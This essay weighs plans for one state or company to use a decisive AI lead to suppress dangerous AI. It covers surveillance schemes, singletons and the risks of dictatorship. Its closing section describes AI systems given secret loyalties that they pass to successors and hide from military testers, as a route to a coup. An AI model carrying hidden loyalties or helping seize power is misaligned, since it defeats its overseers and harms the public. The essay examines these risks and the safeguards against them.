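From July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This monopoly is the closest historical test of the plan, because the Americans had a powerful new weapon, knew a rival was trying to build it too, and had a strong reason to prevent that. Their lead lasted four years, about four times as long as Turchin allows.

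The United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into control. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have managed dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1948 the Soviets blockaded West Berlin, although they still had no bomb. American leaders did not attack. Winter-Levy says they expected the public to reject a preemptive nuclear strike, and that they did not want another war or the blame for starting one.

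It is less certain that the United States could have won. A commenter under Grace's summary suggested that it might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The American stockpile was small enough to support the second view for most of the period, with nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948.

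The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949, US intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb less than two months later. A government relying on that estimate and planning to act in the last year of its lead would have missed its chance.

The Spanish had more than better weapons when they conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. A few hundred soldiers began each conquest, but large numbers of local allies joined them, and epidemics killed many of their opponents. The defenders also had no way to retaliate against Spain, whereas nuclear powers could retaliate against a modern state that tried to control them.

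A government might do more to prevent dangerous AI than the United States did to prevent a Soviet bomb in the 1940s, because American leaders expected to be able to live with one. They might have taken greater risks if they had believed that it would destroy the world by accident. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, while anyone who tried to stop Russia or China today would face hundreds of them.

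### How long do AI leads last now?

Leads in publicly available AI are much shorter than four years. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the strongest public models by some months. A lead that short leaves little time for even one of Turchin's steps.

Faster research could allow more progress in those months. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reported faster progress at Anthropic. If research became twice as fast, a six-month lead would represent as much progress as a one-year lead did before. If only one company sped up, its lead would also grow, but rivals can use AI for their own research.

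These comparisons are of little use for judging secret military systems. A narrow AI for tracking submarines would not appear in any public ranking, and its owner would have to guess how far behind its rivals were.

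## Could the winner really stop dangerous AI, and for how long?

Even if one of these routes gave a state or company a decisive lead, dangerous AI would still be possible. Turchin writes that domination is "not final solution", because the winner would still have to deal with every later threat, above all another AI more sophisticated than its own. Even if one campaign were enough to win, the winner would have to prevent dangerous AI in every country for as long as the danger lasts.

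### Why destroying the hardware once is not enough

If nanomachines burned every GPU but left the chip factories standing, new chips would start to appear within about six months. If the machines destroyed the factories too, rebuilding would take much longer, but researchers could spend the time looking for ways to manage with fewer chips.

Governments would also want to punish the team responsible. One critic of pivotal acts argued in 2022 that every government would treat the team as an enemy and destroy it unless it could defend itself. Governments would then rebuild their chip industries in a more hostile world, with stronger reasons to race. So the team would need an AI that could defeat every army. To keep society from collapsing, the team would also have to become the government or control the existing ones. The critic thought an AI that could do all this safely would be about as hard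 to build as a fully aligned superintelligence. It would certainly have to be much more general than an AI that designs nanomachines.

This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on a limited AI because general ones are so hard to align. The objection is strongest if the winner is a company. A nuclear superpower already has an army, diplomats and officials, so it needs less from its AI. It could also leave other governments in place and demand only that they stop dangerous AI projects. Another participant in the discussion suggested a contract in which developers would promise to stop their projects if the first developer to succeed asked them to, in return for good treatment. The winner would then have to coerce only those who refused to sign or broke their promise. But it would still have to find them, and skill at designing molecules would not help it do that.

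### Machines and emulations as guards

Perhaps the winner could prevent dangerous AI without governing anyone. One suggestion is to release nanomachines that destroy GPUs, do almost nothing else and are extremely hard to eradicate. The person who suggested this did not think it very realistic. The critic replied that people would find ways to get around the machines' definition of a GPU.

Companies would probably switch to other kinds of chip, since AI can be trained on them and Google already trains models on processors of its own design. If the machines targeted every fast processor, they would also destroy phones and hospital equipment. Engineers could design chips that fell outside a narrower definition. The owner could keep updating the definition, but would then need a way to send the machines new instructions and a designer who could keep up with the world's chip engineers.

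Andrew Critch imagined a network of emitters that would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. He wanted many institutions to build it together. Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to a country that refused. Emitters are much easier to build than nanomachines, but somebody still has to decide which equipment to shut down.

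Another suggestion is to use AI to create emulations, or uploaded human minds. Thousands of copies of the best available thinkers, running very fast, could follow AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Most of the world's computers would then not have to be destroyed. In an example on Arbital, fifty emulated researchers run 10,000 times faster than ordinary people. Each would experience about 27 years in a day, and together they would do half a million years of thinking in a year.

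The emulations' speed would not make the people who act for them any faster. If an inspector took two days to reach a suspicious building, the emulations would experience a 55-year wait. They would also need a surveillance system, because they could study only data from sensors and informants' reports. And an AI that understood the brain well enough to emulate it might have to be quite general. One participant suggested having a limited AGI build just the scanning machinery, which people would test on living tissue and then on increasingly complex animals before using it on themselves. That would make the AI's task easier, but the tests would take time.

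### Goertzel's AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described an AI that would do both the monitoring and the enforcing. It would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories and self-driving cars.

Its builders would require it to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, and to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions, and hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also be strongly inhibited from changing its built-in goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose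 if they knew about it in advance.

Some of these rules could conflict. If a strong majority wanted superintelligence early, the Nanny could not block it without breaking the last rule. The Nanny must also avoid getting smarter quickly while the people it protects spend up to two centuries learning how to build something smarter. When asked how the Nanny would recognise such a threat, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. But human researchers, unlike the chimps, would have AI to help them.

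Goertzel admits that setting up the Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install it without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. He considers both possible. He also concedes that there is no perfect way to specify the Nanny's goals, and that if someone found a fatal flaw soon after launch, it would be too late to undo the mistake.

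### Turchin's AI Police

Turchin's AI Police would identify every laboratory and researcher able to do dangerous AI research, and install equipment in every capable research centre to monitor for early signs of forbidden work. His model is predictive policing in New Orleans, where the police used Palantir software to pick out potential criminals from their social network activity and then watched them more closely.

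Even a very accurate system of this kind would flag many innocent people. Suppose a million people have the skills to do forbidden research and 100 of them are doing it. If the system correctly classifies 99% of both groups, it will catch 99 of the guilty and also flag 9,999 innocent people, or 101 for each guilty person it catches. The police could investigate everyone flagged, but the system would still miss one of the 100, and that person might be able to build a dangerous AI.

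According to Turchin, the AI Police would do what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots. He worries that it would develop one at its own centre, as overcentralised systems often do. This is especially dangerous because the people running the system would have the data, computers and AI to start a forbidden project themselves. He suggests replacing the central authority with a network in which everyone can see what everyone else is doing. But if that included the details of AI research, anyone could copy them.

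Turchin also observes that some AIs could help their owners win control but not keep it. An owner who won through superior intelligence-gathering could use the same AI for policing right away, but one who won with an AI that plans nuclear war could not. That winner, he writes, would have to invent additional solutions quickly. The owner of an AI that designs nanomachines would have the same problem.

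### Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If such a technology were easy to use, a government would have to stop everyone who tried to use it.

In his example, everybody would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag would send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI would classify what the wearer is doing. If something looked suspicious, a human officer would watch the feed and could question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The system would blur intimate body parts, and both AI and people would monitor the officers for abuse.

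Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1% of world GDP if its cost fell to about $140 per person per year, which is about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks it might even pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime. But the $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of the current cost.

The tags would be good at catching a person writing forbidden code, because the cameras would film the screen without the police having to break any encryption. They would be much less useful for detecting AI agents doing research in a data centre with nobody watching. A system for preventing dangerous AI would therefore have to monitor computers at least as closely as people.

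Bostrom adds that when states themselves have a reason to use the dangerous technology, surveillance within each country is not enough, and strong global governance is needed. He writes that one superpower could in theory provide this if it became dominant enough to impose a stabilisation scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He does not recommend this, and says a full assessment would have to consider the serious dangers of such power. He later told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what stabilising the world would require.

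Timing is a problem for all these systems. Turchin expects a decisive advantage to last no more than a year, while Bostrom thinks his surveillance system would take many years to build, not counting the time needed to win political support. The essay *Please don't win the AI race*, which favours a treaty between the United States and China, also predicts that enforcing a moratorium would take years. So the winner could lose its lead before its police were ready. Bostrom suggests building such a system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he concedes that even this would make oppression more likely.

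### How small a computer would the winner have to watch?

Large training runs are relatively easy to find because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A winner could begin by watching the large data centres, but the computers that matter would get smaller as algorithms improved. If training a certain model takes C₀ operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

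C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of 3. The table starts with a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train. Its last column gives the number of H100s needed to train it in one year if each chip achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

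| Years from now | Operations if g = 3 | Operations if g = 6 | H100s if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 7,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 220 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 37 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² | 6 |

MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. After about three and a half years of progress at the sixfold rate, a cluster of that size could train the model in a year. At the threefold rate, reaching that point would take between five and six years. Better chips would shorten both times. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, although a winner that controlled the chip factories could stop that improvement.

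The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues combined scores from many tests into a single measure of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k · log F + b

Here k is how much extra computation helps and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within each family differed in size but used the same training methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The three families give central estimates of about 4, 5 and 20 for this factor, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. With a factor of 1, the limit would never erode. With a factor of 50, the model would take fewer than 10²¹ operations to train after three years.

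The calculation also assumes that new algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many help large runs more. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰. If this is common, small hidden clusters will catch up more slowly than the table shows.

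Nobody knows how much computation dangerous AI would take, so 10²⁶ is only a convenient starting point. If the true figure were 100 times higher, the winner would gain about two and a half years at the sixfold rate.

Powerful models already need less computation than outsiders had assumed. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, some took far fewer, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that Anthropic had recommended since June that the threshold for regulation be lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations.

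In backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong noted that some plans for international agreements would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. The user warned that if strong models need so little computation, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already. Another user pointed out that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's largest models might still have taken more than 10²⁶. Even for those models, the sixfold rate would offset a tenfold difference in about 15 months.

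A winner could regulate what models can do instead of how much computation they take. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses one possible measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before later training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees advantages in this but notes that loss leaves out the effects of later training. Measuring loss could help a winner supervise laboratories that cooperate, but it would not help find secret ones, because testing a model requires access to it.

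### Would banning research help?

Slowing research would help much more than tightening the limit on chips. Let H be the number of operations that a hidden cluster can perform in a year. The time until that cluster can train the model in a year is

T = log(C₀ / H) / log g

For 16 H100s, H is about 2 × 10²³. At the sixfold rate, cutting the permitted cluster to a tenth of that size would add only about 1.3 years. If a ban made algorithmic research ten times slower, T would rise from 3.5 years to 35.

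Bostrom makes a similar case for restricting particular kinds of research. Enriching uranium with lasers could let people make bomb material in smaller buildings and with less energy. He would discourage research on this method because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth the extra danger. More efficient training methods likewise make AI easier to build in secret. Bostrom warns that such restrictions can provide more time but cannot by themselves protect against a lasting danger.

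A worldwide ban would probably slow progress a lot at first. It would close the leading laboratories, stop them from publishing and prevent the large experiments that show which methods work at scale. A small secret group would struggle to replace those experiments. But research is harder to detect than a data centre, since a few people can work out an idea on paper and test it on a few chips.

AI would make the ban harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* observes that most algorithmic progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, which AI might automate relatively early. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was already helping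 with the research. A ban on human researchers alone would leave this help in place, so the winner would also have to control the models that could do the research, including the open-weight ones that people have already downloaded.

### Pressure inside the winning group

Even if the winner stopped every outside project, its own members might have reasons to hurry. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* illustrates this with a deliberately favourable scenario. A group has enhanced its members' intelligence in several rounds, trying each method on only a quarter of them in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that turns them into emulations and permanently removes the threat from rival projects. They now have unlimited time to design a final superintelligence, which the limited AI will let them launch if a majority votes for it.

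The people who received the latest enhancement then discover that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they can vote to take away the changed members' influence. The changed members can protect their new values only by getting a superintelligence launched before the others notice the change. They are the most capable members of the group, so they may be able to persuade the rest that waiting is dangerous. They might be right, because the next enhancement could change people's values in ways nobody can predict.

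The group already has a popular proposal for what the superintelligence should aim at, but nobody has studied it thoroughly, so it may contain a serious flaw. The essay gives a real example, a well-known proposal for combining everyone's wishes into goals for a superintelligence. That proposal gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and nobody noticed for years. People who are good enough at engineering to build the AI may not be good at finding this kind of mistake.

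The essay concedes that every added detail makes its scenario less likely. But the same pressure can arise without enhanced people or secret changes. In another version, ordinary citizens control the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority can launch a superintelligence. A large majority supports one design, but a minority with different values grows every year. If support stands at 70% and falls by one percentage point a year, the majority has a little over three years to act, after which it may never get another chance.

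Removing outside competition may not give people as much time as they need, because governments often hurry to finish things before an election or a change of leader. That pressure could be stronger when choosing a superintelligence's goals, which would matter far more than any ordinary law. A rule that nobody may launch a superintelligence for a fixed period would help, if no faction could repeal it. Goertzel's Nanny would enforce something like this. He accepts the drawback that if people worked out how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180.

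### What would end the period of control?

The longer the winner has to stay in control, the more likely it also is to fail at some point. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that it loses control or misses a secret project. It would then have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, but only a 13% chance of lasting 200. A 90% chance of lasting 200 years would require an annual risk of about 0.05%. The winner therefore needs to use the time to make advanced AI safe, and needs a way to know when it has succeeded.

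Turchin sees a problem with both outcomes his plan allows, banning more advanced AI or developing it slowly. A world government that refused to use such AI might fail to foresee new dangers, but one that used it would again face the problem of controlling it. He also thinks a state that took over the world would probably have nationalist or sectarian motives and might keep underestimating the dangers of its own AI.

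A winner that planned to allow advanced AI eventually would have to decide when alignment had been solved. If it decided too early, it could cause the catastrophe it had taken power to prevent, but if it were too cautious or wanted to keep power, it could always say that more work was needed. Goertzel does give his Nanny a 200-year deadline, although he suggests launching it again for another couple of centuries if the problem is still unsolved. The deadline also relies on the builders knowing how to give a superhuman AI a goal that it will keep for 200 years, which would mean they had already solved a large part of the alignment problem.

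## Would rule by a singleton or a benevolent dictator be acceptable?

A winner able to hold back dangerous AI for decades could also do almost anything else. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, or close to one. Some writers think the world would be safer with a singleton even if AI were harmless, while others rank one among the worst things that could happen. They often have different kinds of singleton in mind.

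### The case for a single authority

Independent states can bring about results that none of them wants, and a singleton could prevent this. Bostrom gives four examples. Arms races are expensive even without a war, and could end in extinction if states fight with future weapons, including ones based on nanotechnology. Rival colonists might burn up the resources of space in a race to settle it, as in a model by Robin Hanson. One group might gain a decisive technological lead and take almost everything for itself. And competition might slowly favour ways of life that spread well but nobody would think worth living, unless some authority changed what competition rewards.

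Dangerous AI is an especially hard case because one careless developer may be enough. Suppose 20 projects each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If half the projects agree to stop, the risk is still almost 10%. An authority that allowed only one equally careful project would cut it to 1%.

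Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder reason in a similar way about molecular manufacturing in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. They expect the technology to let many governments, groups and even individuals kill every unprotected person, and they think there is a substantial chance that at least one powerful actor would be insane. They conclude that, unless somebody prepares adequate defences, as few actors as possible should try to get such weapons. But they regard even a sole holder as a danger, and they name domination by governments with nanotechnology as one of the two greatest risks, alongside war.

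*Singleton* extends the case for a single world government to other threats. Such a government would make nuclear war less likely, could respond to a pandemic with one strategy instead of many national ones, and would make rules for AI and synthetic biology at least conceivable. The essay makes one important exception, because a stable tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, because people have organised themselves on larger and larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. If so, what kind of singleton forms matters more than whether one does. However, the trend could stop at a handful of large blocs, and the number of independent countries has grown since 1945.

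### What one authority could look like

A singleton could leave most of life alone. Bostrom warns against assuming it would be a rigid, meddling bureaucracy. A democratic singleton could contain countless groups with different aims, as a liberal state does. A superintelligent machine might only guarantee security and do a few other jobs, and people might hardly notice it.

| Form | Who decides | How people could correct a mistake |
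|---|---|---|
| World democracy | Voters and their representatives | Elections and courts |
| Treaty system | Member governments | Renegotiation, or withdrawal if the others allow it |
| Dictatorship | One person or a small group | Persuading or removing the ruler |
| Machine | Its builders at first, then perhaps the machine alone | Whatever method the builders left in place |

A treaty system fits the definition only loosely. Under MIRI's draft agreement, member states would keep control of their own taxes and territory, and the United States and China could each block decisions. But the members would jointly hold the one power that matters here, the power to stop dangerous AI projects. The argument about careless developers supports an authority that controls AI, and that controls other things only where it must to enforce the ban.

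### From one authority to one ruler

Anyone arguing for a benevolent dictator must also claim that there is no time to set up a shared authority, that the project cannot consult the people affected without losing its lead or inviting an attack, and that whoever ends up in charge will use the power well.

Nate Soares makes the claim about speed in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a healthy worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. He writes that since there isn't one, the job "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He supports modest attempts to coordinate but thinks a single global project can't be achieved, and he expects that a committee would design the future badly.

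The claim about speed supports an emergency act much better than it supports a dictatorship. A shortage of time can justify acting without permission, as when a fire crew breaks down a door, but it cannot justify keeping control afterwards. The winner would also need years to build a worldwide surveillance system, and could consult other governments during that time.

The need for secrecy is a good reason to hide technical details, and sometimes to hide a plan from an enemy, but it is a weaker reason to hide the plan from everybody. In the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against another country without each other's consent. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions this agreement as a model for sharing decisions about AI between countries. A secret project could likewise give a veto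 to allies, judges or members of a legislature. But it could not safely consult the rival country it meant to overpower, so that country's people would come under an authority they had no part in creating.

The claim that a sole ruler could be trusted is the hardest to defend. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017), Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann reject the search for a trustworthy ruler. They regard any takeover by a single AI, fast or slow, as a benevolent dictatorship "at best". They write that political philosophers spent centuries asking who should rule and made progress only when they asked whether there had to be a single ruler. They take this from Karl Popper, who wanted institutions that limit the damage a bad ruler can do. A project that gives its leaders unlimited power removes those limits, however carefully it chose the leaders.

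### The caretaker

Soares agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He wants the group to end the danger and then pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress. He points out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent 2,000 years ago, and that the same would be true of any modern society. He also wants the group to put off every lasting decision until the danger is over, so that nobody has to hurry.

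He gives several reasons for optimism. People have a good record of solving hard scientific problems when they have time. Alignment researchers have already thought about how to hand over such power and have made some progress. Anyone who manages to align an AGI must be unusually competent and sane, and he expects such people to be more willing than most to give up control. As far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers are trying to avoid imposing their own values.

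The last two reasons are about the people who build the AI, but they may not control it. In July 1945 about 70 scientists on the atomic bomb project signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that urged President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a public chance to surrender. Truman did not see it before the bombs fell. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its best models with just a letter. A government that learned of a decisive technology would probably take charge of it, whatever its inventors had planned.

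A commenter on the essay made a different objection, that no procedure for handing over the future is neutral. Soares had in mind indirect methods such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The commenter argued that people's values could develop in many directions, depending on their starting point and the AI's method of extrapolation. Someone has to choose the method, and the choice will reflect that person's values. The commenter did not think this was a disaster, but wanted supporters to stop describing the result as free of anyone's influence.

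Another participant replied that people would probably agree on the most important questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. Many other questions don't require agreement, because the universe is large enough for different groups to live in different ways. This works when people mainly care about their own lives, but less well when they object to what others do, for instance if one group wants to create minds that another believes will suffer.

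Even handing power to familiar institutions would involve a choice of this kind. Each country has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, so a citizen of Tuvalu has roughly 140,000 times as much weight as a citizen of India. An assembly that gave each person equal weight would make very different decisions. The caretaker would have to choose one of these assemblies or a compromise between them, and none of these choices would be neutral.

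### What would make the holder give up power?

A caretaker might sincerely promise to hand over power and later change its mind. Roman dictators took office to handle an emergency and normally had to leave within six months. The custom lasted for centuries, but in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. By then he commanded the armies, and nobody could make him obey the limit.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes safeguards for governments that use AI in a crisis. Emergency systems would shut down automatically on a fixed date. Independent boards could withdraw permission earlier, officials would have to report publicly on what the systems did, and the law would distinguish temporary powers from permanent ones. These rules are sensible in an ordinary state, where courts, voters and other officials can enforce them. A singleton, by definition, can defeat any threat to its supremacy,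 so nobody outside it could enforce them.

The limits would therefore have to be part of the controls before anyone won. For example, nine people in different institutions could hold keys, and each extension of emergency powers would need approval from at least five of them. If each keyholder has an independent 30% chance of wrongly approving an extension, the chance that at least five do so is about 10%, compared with 30% if one person decides alone. But if a single leader appoints all nine, their decisions are no longer independent and the benefit mostly disappears.

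If the whole system shut down automatically, dangerous projects could start again the next day. Its designers would need to make the holder's powers to govern people expire while keeping the powers that prevent dangerous AI. That may be impossible if both depend on the same surveillance network.

The kind of AI also affects how often the holder faces temptation. Arbital notes that the builders of a sovereign AI, one that acts on its own authority, are tempted mainly while they are developing it, when they may not yet have much more power than anyone else. The users of a task-directed AGI are tempted for as long as they use it, because it keeps taking their orders. Choosing a sovereign would remove this continuing temptation, but any mistake in the values its builders gave it could be permanent. With a task-directed AGI, people can still change their minds about what to ask for, if those giving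 the orders are willing to listen.

### Who would get the power?

People who want to rule the world may be worse than average at ruling it. Suppose a fraction f of the people who might end up in charge would abuse their power, and each of them is k times as likely as anyone else to get it. The chance that the eventual holder is one of them is

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If 5% of the candidates are dangerous and ambition makes them ten times as likely as the others to win, the chance of a dangerous winner is 34%. If they are only half as likely to win, the chance is less than 3%. Soares in effect argues that dangerous candidates are less likely than others to win, because aligning an AGI takes unusual competence and good sense. That could be true of researchers, but people do not usually become generals, presidents or company heads through their skill at alignment.

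Turchin is more pessimistic about the state he expects to win. It might look rational and conservative from outside but be a mafia state, whose officials keep the profits and leave the public with the losses. Such a government is worse at strategy because it cares mainly about its own survival and quick gains. Turchin fears that a corrupt world government would eventually fail catastrophically, and that people fighting it might turn to terrorism on a catastrophic scale.

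One could reply that even a corrupt ruler would want to live, and so would ban AI that might kill everyone. This is a good reply if the danger is obvious. But the police enforcing the ban could sell exemptions, and a ruler looking for a quick advantage could approve a risky project because its promised benefits were large. Corruption is harder to tolerate here than in most kinds of policing because a single exemption might be enough to kill everyone.

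### Totalitarian rule without end

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on lasting totalitarianism for the same book as Phoenix and Treder. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the 20th century, but the worst ones did not last. Caplan thinks this was mostly luck rather than inevitable. The Nazis lost power only because they lost a war, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died.

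He argues that totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China because their leaders changed. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. Economic failure was not the cause, since both regimes were secure while millions of their people were starving. The new leaders were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain totalitarian rule, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were happier and richer. A regime could hide this by cutting itself off from other countries, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

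A totalitarian world state would have no rivals, so its future leaders would never see a better alternative, and it could stagnate without any risk of conquest. Bostrom lists similar protections that a bad singleton would remove. People can now emigrate from a badly run country, other states can overtake it or intervene, and its reformers can copy what works elsewhere. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Ilya Somin stresses emigration, arguing that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

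Caplan expects better surveillance to matter less than one might think, because totalitarian regimes were already stable without it. He worries more about technology that solves the problem of succession. A regime might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep secret sceptics out of the leadership, or extend the life of its dictator. AI could also solve the problem. Forethought suggests that leaders who seize power could stay in control indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals. There might then never be a successor who could become disillusioned or be swayed by seeing another country.

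These regimes were also bad at noticing disasters. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and officials had learned that it was dangerous to report bad news. This would be a serious weakness in a government whose main job was to notice dangerous AI projects early. But Caplan observes that Stalin got nuclear weapons remarkably quickly once he made them his priority. A totalitarian singleton might therefore enforce a ban ruthlessly but be slow to learn that its methods had stopped working.

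On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork. His estimate does not assume that somebody has carried out a pivotal act, and the chance would probably be higher if somebody had.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect against totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government will begin democratically but could later decay, with no free country left as a safety valve. He doubted that anyone could use AI or nanotechnology to impose one, because modern communications would prevent the first mover from keeping its monopoly long enough. That would make tyranny less likely, but only because the plan itself would be less likely to work.

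A commenter under Caplan's earlier summary on Econlib (2005) defended a planned world democracy, arguing that it would have balanced institutions and that a would-be despot could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse for emergency powers. Another commenter answered that governments already ignore written limits on their power, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Dangerous AI could also replace the foreign enemy as a permanent threat that the government could cite whenever it wanted more power, and most citizens would be unable to check the government's claims.

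Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could become the excuse for a world government more harmful than the threats themselves. But he wrote on Econlib that, of all the dangers in the book, only nuclear war gave him pause, so he was comparing tyranny with an AI risk he thought very small. James Hughes objected to this way of thinking in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), saying that both government and anarchy have risks. Someone who thinks unaligned AI will probably kill everyone could accept Caplan's whole analysis and still prefer a singleton, though they would have good reason to try almost any democratic or treaty-based version before a dictatorship.

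### How AI could help someone seize power

Rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order, and workers can strike. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that this protection could disappear once AI surpasses the best human experts at such things as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can also control robots. The report identifies three dangers:

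- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that stays hidden until the right moment.
- A few people could get exclusive access to abilities that help with a coup.

These dangers reinforce one another. In one scenario, the head of an AI company replaces its researchers with obedient AIs and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and the army eventually buys systems descended from them. The army tests these systems, but the company understands hidden loyalties better than the testers do. The head of the company can then seize power without relying on human conspirators who might reveal the plan.

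There are other ways to get an army. A head of state could insist that military robots obey even illegal orders from the commander-in-chief. Someone with much better hacking tools could take over the state's robots. Or a group could secretly design and build its own weapons, which comes closest to the nanotechnology plan. Plotters may not need to beat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. AI could also assist a more traditional coup, or help an elected leader remove the limits on their office one by one.

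A strictly narrow AI would be less dangerous in this respect. An AI that designs molecular machines could give its owners a weapon, but it could not run their police, staff their ministries or replace their soldiers, so they would still depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. That would also make it harder to enforce a worldwide ban. If they used a more general AI to solve that problem, they would also remove people's ability to check their power by refusing.

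According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), automating important state functions could reduce the human support someone needs to seize power or strengthen their hold on it. Power may also concentrate without a coup. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes among its risks the concentration of power and resources among those who own or can use powerful AI. One expert imagined the three largest AI companies collecting enormous amounts of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. A supporter of a singleton could therefore argue that refusing to create one does not guarantee that power will stay dispersed.

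Forethought recommends several safeguards. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. No single person should control enough military AI to carry out a coup, and armies should buy systems that rely on several independent AI projects. Outside auditors should check the models, their training data and the code for secret loyalties. Developers should store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places so that others can later check whether anyone has altered the model. Security measures must restrain senior executives as well as outsiders.

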